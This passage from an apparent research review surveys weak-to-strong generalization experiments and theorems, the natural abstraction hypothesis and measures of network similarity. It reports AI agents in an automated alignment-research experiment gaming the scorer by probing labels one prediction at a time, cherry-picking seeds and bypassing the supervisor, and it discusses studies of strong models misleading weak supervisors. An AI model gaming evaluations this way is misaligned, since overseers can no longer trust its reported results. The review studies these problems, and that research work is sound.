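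Their remedy uses several supervisors. The student first learns from examples they all agree on, then adjusts how much weight to give each supervisor as training continues. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one was best. This should help when supervisors make different mistakes, but not when they all make the same ones.

Lang and colleagues show more clearly how much a better supervisor helps. They trained the same student, Qwen-14B, on labels from either GPT-2, which is old and very weak, or the stronger Qwen-1.8B. Their own method estimates whether the student can answer each question correctly. If it probably can, the method trains it on its own answer. Otherwise, the method uses a weak label adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The table gives PGR in percent.

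| Task | Supervisor | Weak labels only | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | GPT-2 | 46 | 61 | 65 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | GPT-2 | 4 | −11 | 15 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | GPT-2 | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 21 | 21 | 45 |

The confidence loss was most useful in the OpenAI experiments when the supervisor was far weaker than the student, but on the reading questions here it made the student worse than GPT-2. The selective method did best in every row, but it uses correct answers to other questions to learn when to rely on the student. It therefore assumes that a model's ability to identify which questions it can answer correctly will carry over to questions nobody can check.

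*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) comes closer to testing behavior, because its students learn to write answers. It generates text by favoring words that alignment training made more likely in a weak model, then trains a stronger model on that text. The average gain over the original model was about 16.5% on instruction-following tests. Those tests measure how good the answers look to a judge, so they don't show what the model does when the judge is wrong.

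### A nearly perfect score that did not transfer

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports the highest PGR. In the experiment, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

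In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at checking code. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It produced a gain of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's own judgments well enough.

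The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even the agents that didn't cheat chose methods by how well they scored against the correct answers.

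Nobody will have such scores for questions that people can't answer, so the result on Sonnet 4 is more informative about the conjecture than the 0.97. However, one failed attempt isn't strong evidence that such methods can't transfer.

### When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

A supervisor's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but a supervisor who always rewards flattery teaches a model to flatter. The August 2026 experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* were an attempt to deal with such systematic mistakes by describing the evaluator in each prompt.

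In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. In training, the prompt stated the value of s, which measures how much the evaluator likes agreement and varied from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with s = 0.

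Models trained without these descriptions agreed with wrong answers 47.9% of the time, about as often as the original model. With the descriptions, the average fell to 21.6%. But three of the nine training runs remained sycophantic, so the average isn't typical of either the failed or the successful runs. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards raised the figure to 47.6%, which shows that the model was using their content.

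The test is easier than it looks because honest answers received more reward than agreement whenever s was below 1, which was the lower half of the training range. The model only had to continue a trend from training, rather than learn honesty from evaluators who all preferred flattery.

In a second experiment, every training article had a progressive or conservative slant, which the prompt named. The test prompt asked for an unbiased article. The trained model scored 64.8% on even-handedness, against 49.8% when the training prompts did not name the slant. The original model had scored 82.0%, so naming the slant prevented less than half of the drop caused by the biased articles.

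### Students with a reason to mislead

A strong model might also have an incentive to be wrong where its supervisor won't notice. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) created such an incentive by giving strong models two conflicting goals. A weak model taught them to prefer harmless answers, while a second source of reward pushed them toward either harmful or helpful ones. The researchers then looked at questions that a strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it.

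When a conflict causes new mistakes, the "deception score" is the share that occur where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one doesn't. Such mistakes appeared in almost all the experiments, and their share grew with the gap in ability between the two models. Putting a medium-sized model between the weak and strong models helped only somewhat.

Part of that growth may occur because a student further ahead of its supervisor can answer more questions that the supervisor can't. Even mistakes scattered at random would then fall on those questions more often. Comparing the score with those questions' share of all questions would show whether students get them wrong more often than chance would predict.

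Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how many of a student's mistakes were made confidently on questions where its supervisor was unsure. Of the quantities they examined, variation in the student's own confidence was most closely associated with these mistakes. This variation could be a useful warning sign. But a student can be confidently wrong without intending to deceive, and neither experiment involved a model that planned to mislead anyone.

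Burns and colleagues' proposal for aligning superhuman systems assumes that the base model is highly intelligent but has no long-term goals, so its good behavior isn't merely a way to get through training. If that is false, a strong model could know exactly what its supervisor meant and still not do it.

### Turning the conjecture into a test

As usually stated, the conjecture doesn't specify how strong the student must be, how weak the supervisor may be, or how much of the performance gap the student should recover. Burns and colleagues ask for a good definition of salience, and suggest that bridging a gap of about four orders of magnitude in compute might be enough. A more exact version based on that figure could be that a student with up to 10,000 times its supervisor's compute, trained by a fixed recipe, recovers at least half the performance gap on at least 90% of a published list of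 tasks. If the list consisted of reward-modeling tasks like ChatGPT's and the recipe were ordinary fine-tuning, the OpenAI results would be strong evidence against this version.

This conjecture is easier to test than the conjecture that honest reporting is simpler. A tester can take any question with a known answer and hide the answer from the student. Small-scale tests are also quick to run. Wen and colleagues published their code and data, and each of their fine-tuning runs took less than two hours. However, outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's reward-modeling experiment, because it used private models and data.

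It is uncertain whether these results apply to the systems a guarantee would cover. Strong models trained on weak labels fail to improve on them when the mistakes in the labels are easy to copy, and a model trained extensively to predict human text may find human mistakes easy to copy. Theorems on weak-to-strong generalization also have to make assumptions about these mistakes. The evidence supports the claim that strong models often do better than their weak labels on tasks they already represent well. It gives much less support to the claim about honest reporting.

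Burns and colleagues propose a better test, in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest models. Children's mistakes are well documented, so a language model could probably imitate them easily, and adults would know the right answers.

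## What theorems on weak-to-strong generalization assume

Several theorems guarantee that a student will do better than its supervisor under stated conditions. The student trains only on the supervisor's labels, so each theorem needs an assumption that explains why the student doesn't copy the supervisor's mistakes.

### The misfit inequality

One possible reason a student can outperform its weaker teacher is that it can't represent the teacher's mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves, with error measured as the average squared difference from the true answers.

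Training selects the student from a fixed set of functions by finding the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The theorem requires the set to contain the true function and to be convex, which means it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions form a convex set, so convexity holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network.

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the labels it trained on. The theorem is

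student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

For the proof, let f be the truth, w the supervisor's labels and s the student's answers. Write ‖a − b‖² for the average squared difference between a and b, and ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of their product. Then

‖w − f‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨w − s, s − f⟩

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The inequality therefore holds unless the last term is negative. If it were negative, moving s slightly toward f would bring it closer to w. The set is convex, so the resulting function would still be in it, which is impossible because s is already the closest function in the set to w.

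The gain comes entirely from supervisor mistakes that the student can't represent. If the set also contains w, the closest function to w is w itself, so the misfit is zero and the student copies its supervisor exactly, with an error of 0.25. A more flexible student's set is more likely to contain the truth, but also more likely to contain the supervisor's mistakes. For a student trained on human text and supervised by a human, the theorem may therefore guarantee almost no gain.

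Without correct answers, a developer can measure the misfit but can't check whether the set contains the truth. If the truth lies at a small distance ε from the set, the bound gets an extra term proportional to √ε. For ε = 0.01, that term is 0.1 times a constant, which could cancel the whole misfit in the example. On one dataset of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for the best supervisor, but the student's error was 1.07. On other molecules the difference was sometimes negative, even though an average squared error can't be. The gain still tracked the misfit fairly well.

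### Same labels, opposite results

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabeled data can't settle whether a student will improve on its supervisor, however much there is. In their example, u, v and z are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. A supervisor labels every input 2u + z + v. The student's features include u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z, and the misfit is 1. Two possible truths give opposite results:

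| True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, labels, trained student and misfit are the same in both cases. Dropping v makes the student worse in the first case, because the supervisor was right about v, and better in the second, because the supervisor was wrong about it. The misfit inequality doesn't apply to either case, since the truth includes v, which the student can't represent.

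Some correct labels would settle the question. Li and Cai prove that the number of labels needed depends on how close the decision is and on the few quantities that unlabeled data don't determine, not on the size of the student's representation. Although this doesn't help with questions nobody can answer, it is encouraging for questions people can answer with enough effort, because a developer could pay experts to check a sample before deployment.

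### When similar inputs must get similar answers

A student may also be unable to copy a mistake because it gives similar inputs, such as paraphrases, the same answer. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies this case for classification. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but labels most paraphrases of it correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy that mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

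The main assumption, called expansion, concerns inputs that share a true label. Expansion with constant c sets a condition on every large enough group of correctly labeled inputs that the student might get right. The share of mislabeled inputs that neighbor the group must be at least c times the group's share of the correctly labeled inputs.

Suppose c is 0.8 and the supervisor mislabels 20% of inputs. The student gets 95% of the correctly labeled inputs right and always gives neighbors the same answer. The neighbors of those inputs include at least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the mislabeled ones, so the student gets these right too. Its error is at most

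0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 24% = 8.8%

Developers usually don't know which labels are correct, so the theorem instead uses how often the student disagrees with its labels, which they can measure. If the student always treats neighbors alike and doesn't disagree with too many labels, then

student error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate. A perfect student would disagree with a share α of the labels, and for that student the bound is below α only if c is above 2/3. A more general version of the theorem lets the student treat some neighbors differently.

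Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. For negative reviews, the estimated c was 0.85, and the student's error was at most 4% in five training runs, against 11% for the rule. For positive reviews, the estimated c was only 0.50, and the student's error reached 35%, against 33% for the rule. The theorem's bounds were 5% and 37%, so they correctly indicated which class would improve.

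The choice of student also matters, because a student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule exactly.

Estimating c before deployment is possible but difficult. The researchers needed true labels, a paraphrasing model, and GPT-4 to write suitable neighbors. They couldn't feasibly search for the group with the worst expansion, so they tried only groups that came up in repeated training runs and may have missed the worst one.

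Systematic human mistakes are likely to violate the assumption. If reviewers always miss a certain kind of bug, they also miss it in similar programs. The mislabeled programs then have few correctly labeled neighbors, so c is close to zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

### Students that could copy but don't

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object that both theorems prevent the student from fitting its supervisor's answers. Such a student may have a different inductive bias without being a stronger model. They study a student that could copy its supervisor but stops training early.

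The supervisor and the student are both two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The student's first layer is much wider. Gradient descent learns the most prominent components of the labels first. If the correct labels are made up of those components and most of the supervisor's error is in the others, stopping training at the right time removes much of the error. If training continues to the end, the student copies the supervisor and the gain disappears. In practice, as in the OpenAI experiments, finding the right time requires correct labels.

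There is also a limit to how much the student can gain. On a scale where answering zero to every question has an error of 1, let L be the supervisor's error. Then

student error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

If the supervisor's error is 0.1, no student's error can fall below about 0.009, and if it is 0.9, the limit is about 0.65. Using each student to supervise the next lowers the limit only to about 0.47 for the whole chain when the first supervisor's error is 0.9. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, under an idealized assumption about the features, some students' error does scale as the square of their supervisor's.

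The limit assumes that the supervisor is as accurate as its features allow. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, drop this assumption and find that a student can improve with more data at the best possible rate even when its supervisor's error doesn't shrink. Human supervisors may not be optimal either, so neither result applies directly to human supervision.

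Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove an even more striking result for yes-or-no questions. Their supervisor has seen so few examples that it does barely better than guessing. The student could represent the supervisor perfectly, and it trains until it fits every weak label. It has more features than training examples, however, so it can fit the wrong labels using many minor features that have little effect on new inputs. Its accuracy is

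½ + arctan(λ)/π

where λ is the ratio of true signal to noise in what it has learned. A ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. As the problem grows, there are two phases. With enough weak labels, λ grows without limit and accuracy approaches 100%. With too few, λ shrinks to zero and the student is reduced to guessing.

This guarantee assumes that the features follow a bell curve and that the truth lies along one of the student's few prominent directions. A developer could look for prominent directions in a model's activations without labels, but would need correct labels to know whether the truth lies along one of them. Wu and Sahai also expect a third phase, in which the student imitates its supervisor, if the direction of the supervisor's mistakes is moderately prominent in the student's features. This may well be the case for common human mistakes.

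A student can improve on its supervisor even without greater capacity or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor and is trained to convergence. With only m labels, the student's solution lies in an m-dimensional space, which is too small to reproduce the supervisor exactly. This limit would disappear with enough labels.

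### What pretraining has to supply

Yao and colleagues found that language models saved early in pretraining did no better than their supervisors. Their theorem gives a possible explanation in a simplified setting, where the right answer depends on how far an input lies along one direction in a d-dimensional space, and the student has to find that direction. The task is hard in the sense that the answers have no overall linear or quadratic trend to follow.

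A random direction is almost perpendicular to the right one. In 10,000 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within a degree of 90. A student that starts from a random direction and trains on a number of examples proportional to the dimension d makes essentially no progress, even if every label is correct. It therefore does worse than its supervisor, whose direction has at least some correlation with the truth.

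The theorem models pretraining as finding the direction in which the inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the right one, training on weak labels keeps the student in a region around the truth. For three example networks, the proof guarantees a region with a radius of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, though in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. A student in this region is closer to the truth than any supervisor outside it. If the supervisor is also inside the region, the bound doesn't show that the student is better.

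The theorem doesn't show that every student needs pretraining. Yao and colleagues claim only that large language models do, and they acknowledge that some students, including those with random features, improve without it.

Two of the theorem's conditions matter for supervision by people. The first is that the main structure in the pretraining data must match the task. A developer can check this indirectly with a linear probe, but the probe requires correct labels. For these checkpoints, the probe's accuracy predicted success better than the pretraining loss did.

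The other condition limits the supervisor's bias, which is the difference between the average pull of the weak labels on the student and the pull of correct labels. A developer could estimate this bias on questions with known answers. Part of the bound on the student's final error is proportional to the square of the bias, and adding more weak labels doesn't remove that part.

### Mistakes with a pattern

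People may also make systematic mistakes because the cases they label differ from the ones they learned on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, but a minority of the photographs have an unusual background. The supervisor learns from one set of photographs and then labels another set for the student, and the share with unusual backgrounds may differ between the two sets.

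If the two shares are equal, the student always improves on its supervisor given enough weak labels. If they differ, it may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. For example, if the supervisor learned from photographs with a 5% minority and labels a set with 15%, the squared difference is 0.01. If the second set has 45%, it is 0.16.

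Human overseers could easily be in this position, because they have learned from a world where clever tampering is rare and might have to label scenes from an AI system that tampers often. A developer could compare the two shares only if it knew which kinds of case matter and could recognize them. Liu and colleagues improved their students by retraining them on the examples where the students were most confident. This doesn't require identifying the minority but, like the confidence loss, it relies on students usually being right when they are confident.

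Another approach is label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labeled examples and writes new answers, which then become its training data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for a model that contains several "concepts", such as personas, and infers from the examples which one its supervisor wants. If the examples leave the model only 90% sure, about 10% of its new answers come from the wrong persona, and collecting more answers in the same way doesn't reduce that share. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves a permanent error in this setting.

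Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized procedure that avoids this error. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's data and in the weak labels, matches each weak concept to the strong concept it most resembles, and uses the strong model's version. In a small test, GPT-4o-mini learned a desired persona this way without losing accuracy. Refinement only partly transferred the persona, and direct training on weak labels made the model less accurate.

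The procedure assumes that a weak version of a concept resembles the right strong concept more than it resembles any other strong concept. This is plausible for personas that differ mainly in style, but it could easily fail for honesty. If a strong model has one concept for what is true and another for what people would say, labels from people who make systematic mistakes will match the second more closely. The procedure would then select the second concept, however much data it had.

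## The conjecture that AI systems learn human concepts

If weak labels only point to a concept that a strong model already has, they work only when the model has the right concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, gives a reason to expect that the model will have it. If the hypothesis is true, the translator inside an honest reporter might also stay short as the predictor grows.

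### Three claims

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the machine needs to know only its angle of rotation. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* generalizes from such cases and divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
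2. Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
3. Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

One argument for the first claim comes from chaos. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their starting positions grows until nobody can predict where a particular ball will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer can still use these later.

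Each claim would help alignment in a different way. If the first is true, people could define "tree" by its role in predicting distant events instead of relying on labeled examples, so a guarantee about trees would refer to something definite. If the second is true, researchers could reuse their work, because a concept they had located in one network would also exist in others. Supervisors mainly need the third, which would let them specify the concept they have in mind with a few labels. None of the claims implies that a system would pursue the right concept or report honestly about it.

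Children offer some everyday evidence for the conjecture, because they learn a new word from a handful of examples. Three yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most eight candidate meanings, so a child must have ruled out nearly all other meanings before hearing the word. But children and their parents have very similar brains, and an AI system may not rule out the same meanings.

### Natural latents

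A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose two conditions that make a latent variable "natural". For data in two parts, X1 and X2, and a latent variable Λ, they are:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
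- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

Mediation ensures that Λ accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two parts, while redundancy excludes anything found in only one of them.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and X1 and X2 are the first and last 500 tosses. An observer who doesn't know the bias and sees 300 heads in the first half has reason to expect about 300 in the second. An observer who knows that the bias is 60% learns nothing about the second half from the first, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the two halves give nearly the same estimate of the bias. The share of heads in 500 tosses is typically within about two percentage points of the bias, since √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022. The parts have to be large because a single toss gives very little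 information about the bias.

In this example, the two conditions conflict slightly. An observer can't determine the exact bias from a finite number of tosses, so let the latent variable be the band the bias falls in, out of ten equal bands such as 60% to 70%. Specifying a band takes 3.3 bits. If every bias is equally likely initially, an observer who has seen one half of the tosses still has about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the band on average. But mediation is now only approximate, because if the first half has 69% heads, the share of heads in the second half will probably also be in the upper part of the band. Narrower bands would reduce this dependence but would be harder to identify from one half.

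Some data have no natural latent variable. An exact one exists only if each of the data's two parts determines some shared quantity on its own, and the parts are independent given that quantity. For example, the heights of a parent and child are correlated, but neither height alone determines exactly what they have in common.

### Translating between two agents

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may use completely different latent variables. It has two conditions:

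1. Alice and Bob divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way and agree on the probability of every combination of the two.
2. X1 and X2 are independent given Alice's latent variable in her model, and given Bob's in his.

Under these conditions, Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent variable is natural. Given any value of Bob's, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, because both are Alice's latent variable. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent variable corresponds to a single value of Alice's.

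For the other direction, Bob could use X1 as his latent variable, since X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of X1 alone. Bob could also use X2, so hers must be a function of X2 alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

With approximation errors, the guarantee becomes

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

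The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's latent variable given Bob's. ε_med measures how far X1 and X2 are from being independent given Bob's variable, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing only X1 or only X2.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The tosses are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The bias therefore determines the more common side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

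### Gaps between the theorem and the hypothesis

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it or carry it out. If Bob's latent variable is an encrypted copy of Alice's, hers is still a function of his, but nobody without the key could compute it. Bob's variable might instead be his complete record of X1. Translating it would mean learning to recognize trees in raw data, which is the problem the translation was supposed to solve. So the theorem puts no limit on the length of the translator that an honest reporter needs.

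In 2023, when the theory was less developed, critics raised the problem of encoding and several others. One of the others is that the result depends on how the agents divide the data. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall but are otherwise independent. If the parts are the two positions, each reveals the side, so the side is a natural latent variable. A physicist could instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. The distance reveals nothing about the side, so under this division the side is not a natural latent variable. Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, which strongly favors dividing the world into nearby regions. This reply is convincing for gears and trees, but less so for contracts and promises.

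The critics also objected that the theorems of the time described infinite limits, whereas people use concepts at finite distances. Wentworth agreed, and the error bounds in the 2025 theorem largely fix this problem. But no theorem shows that real-world summaries are small or that trained networks use them. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that trained networks would use them. A natural latent variable is the smallest one that makes the parts independent, so it should suit a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest one that every part reveals, so it should suit a learner that can't rely on any single input.

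Another objection is that physical theories rarely reduce to one another cleanly, whereas the hypothesis suggests that human concepts will survive when a more capable learner finds a deeper theory. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory the rate changes with height, so Galileo's law is strictly false. The temperature of a simple gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules.

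Under the theorem, a natural latent variable in an old theory has a counterpart in a new one if the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and the new theory fully accounts for the connection between them. The old theory doesn't have to reduce cleanly to the new one. Galileo's constant rate therefore carries over with a small error. This is a good answer for concepts from theories that predict well, but it doesn't apply to concepts from theories that predict badly. Some of the ideas people use to discuss right and wrong may come from such theories.

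### Different sensors and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts mainly because they are similar to each other, not because of the structure of the world. In its first example, two systems with identical goals explore the same world, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the system with the color camera will form the concept "blue". Most defenders of the hypothesis would attribute this difference to the cameras, so the hypothesis seems to require that learners have similar sensors.

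Its example about goals is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can turn each pixel black or white. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white border around a black 4-by-4 square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "middle square". If the hypothesis applies only to learners with the same sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, it amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

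A defender replied in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural* that learners need not have similar sensors, although those with very different sensors have to be more capable before they converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their science improved. Goals and constraints need not be similar either, as long as they reward general-purpose abilities and the learner acquires them. Less capable learners will use only some of the natural concepts, and their sensors and goals influence which ones.

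Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then need to predict the other's moves, which would give it a reason to learn the other's concepts.

These replies preserve the hypothesis by narrowing it to capable, general-purpose learners. That is acceptable for alignment, which mostly concerns such systems. It also means the pixel game can't refute the hypothesis, because the game doesn't reward general ability.

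### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) proposes a weaker hypothesis, with a different explanation for why learners often agree. It compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under the same laws of fluid motion. That shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look very different. Concepts may likewise converge among learners under similar pressures but vary with architecture or training method.

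The main evidence against the conjecture comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make it confidently label an apple as a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches the human one on natural images but diverges when someone makes small changes to an image in search of a difference.

Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, which made them much harder to fool. The changes that did fool them also made sense to people. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white areas as snow. The data contained the human-like concept, but whether a network learned it depended on a design choice.

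One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal. The commenter conceded that if learners had to share more than this, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting. The classifiers suggest that learners do have to share more, at least at the level of ability those networks had. A defender can still predict that the difference will disappear in more capable systems, but that would need testing.

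### What would count as evidence against it

*Abstractions are not Natural* reports that defenders of the hypothesis gave different answers when the author asked what would refute it. One said that a lack of convergence among learners with different goals and constraints would be a standard refutation. Another said that it would count against the hypothesis if different AI systems represented reality differently, but considered it true to some degree under restricted assumptions, not simply true or false.

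This disagreement reflects the hypothesis's main weakness, its vague quantifiers. "A wide variety" of learners could mean nearly all of them or just a few families of neural network, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how to measure "approximately the same". If only "most" learners must converge, a defender can dismiss any single failure. If the claim is only that some natural concepts exist, the counting numbers might be enough to make it true.

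The hypothesis's most distinctive prediction is that natural concepts form a discrete set. A learner might track a gear's speed s, its temperature T, or both. It could also track only a combination from a continuous range, such as s²T or s³T. If capable learners regularly tracked different combinations, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, however "most" is defined.

The natural latent conditions also allow a more exact version of the conjecture. A tester could publish a family of simulated worlds, each with a known natural latent variable, and a recipe for training networks to predict these worlds while pursuing one of 20 different goals. The conjecture could then be that a linear probe recovers the latent variable to within 0.1 bits in at least 90% of the trained networks that predict nearly as well as possible. A few hundred small training runs could refute this. Without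 the restriction to linear probes, a network that merely stored its input would pass.

Such a test does well on the second and third of the four questions for conjectures about generalization, because the tester built the world and anyone can easily rerun the probe. Finding the natural concepts would be difficult in a more realistic simulation. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* acknowledges that the obvious calculation is infeasible there, and proposes first building a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that finds them in any environment. The ultimate test would be to apply this algorithm to the real world and see whether it returns concepts that people recognize.

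Small networks that lack human concepts don't refute the hypothesis, because it applies only to sufficiently capable systems. A very large system, on the other hand, might have room for finer concepts that people can't follow. Today's language models are also poor evidence for human compatibility because they learn from human text. The absence of a refutation means little, since few people are looking for one. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

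### Trees, deception and human values

The hypothesis may hold for some concepts and not others. "Tree" is among the best candidates. A tree can be recognized from any large piece of it, and knowing that something is a tree helps predict its leaves, its roots and how it will burn, which would be useful to learners with quite different goals. A system could still have a slightly different concept that matches the human one on every ordinary tree, as the apple classifier did.

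Deception is harder to judge. Any system that predicts people needs to represent both what they believe and what is true. Deception is a relation between the two, so a capable learner could easily form the concept. But its boundaries are less clear than those of the concept "tree", because people disagree about whether a misleading true statement or a convenient silence counts as deception.

Successful deception also tends to remove the redundancy that natural latent variables require. If a thief tampers perfectly with a camera, nobody can infer the theft from the footage, although they still could from the thief's bag. A predictor that sees only the footage may therefore have no natural latent variable for the theft. Even if it represents the theft, what people will believe may be an equally natural concept, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a reporter that describes the theft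 rather than what people will believe.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* says that the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural concepts. How much people value each of them is a separate question, and the answer varies between cultures. The commenter who defended universal pressures guesses that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural concept. Another commenter suggests that it is a convergent concept, which human cultures share because people evolved as social primates, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might lack it.

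A language model could still learn the human concept of goodness by predicting what people write. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that some people see this in Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, but warns that the model's concept might stop matching the human one once somebody optimizes hard for the model's version. Researchers can search for such failures in a model's concept of an apple, because anyone can see that an altered picture still shows an apple. But people may disagree about whether an altered case is still good, so nobody could be sure whether the model had made a mistake.

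## Measurements of convergence between networks and with humans

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, networks trained separately should organize the same things in similar ways. Several groups tested this in 2026 using many of the same models and much of the same data, but they reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they measured similarity differently.

### Two measures of similarity

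A network's activations for an image or a sentence are a list of numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point. They can compare two networks by checking whether the same inputs have points close together in both. Comparing the coordinates directly would be meaningless, because nothing makes the fifth number in one network correspond to the fifth in the other.

Neighbor overlap measures how similarly two networks represent a set of items, such as 1,024 images with captions. For each image, experimenters find the 10 other images closest to it in a vision network and the 10 other captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score is the fraction of items the two lists share, averaged over all images. If the lists for a picture of a lighthouse share three items, that picture scores 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01.

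Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which uses every pair of items. Each network gives a table of the similarities between all pairs. Let A and B be the two tables, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. Then

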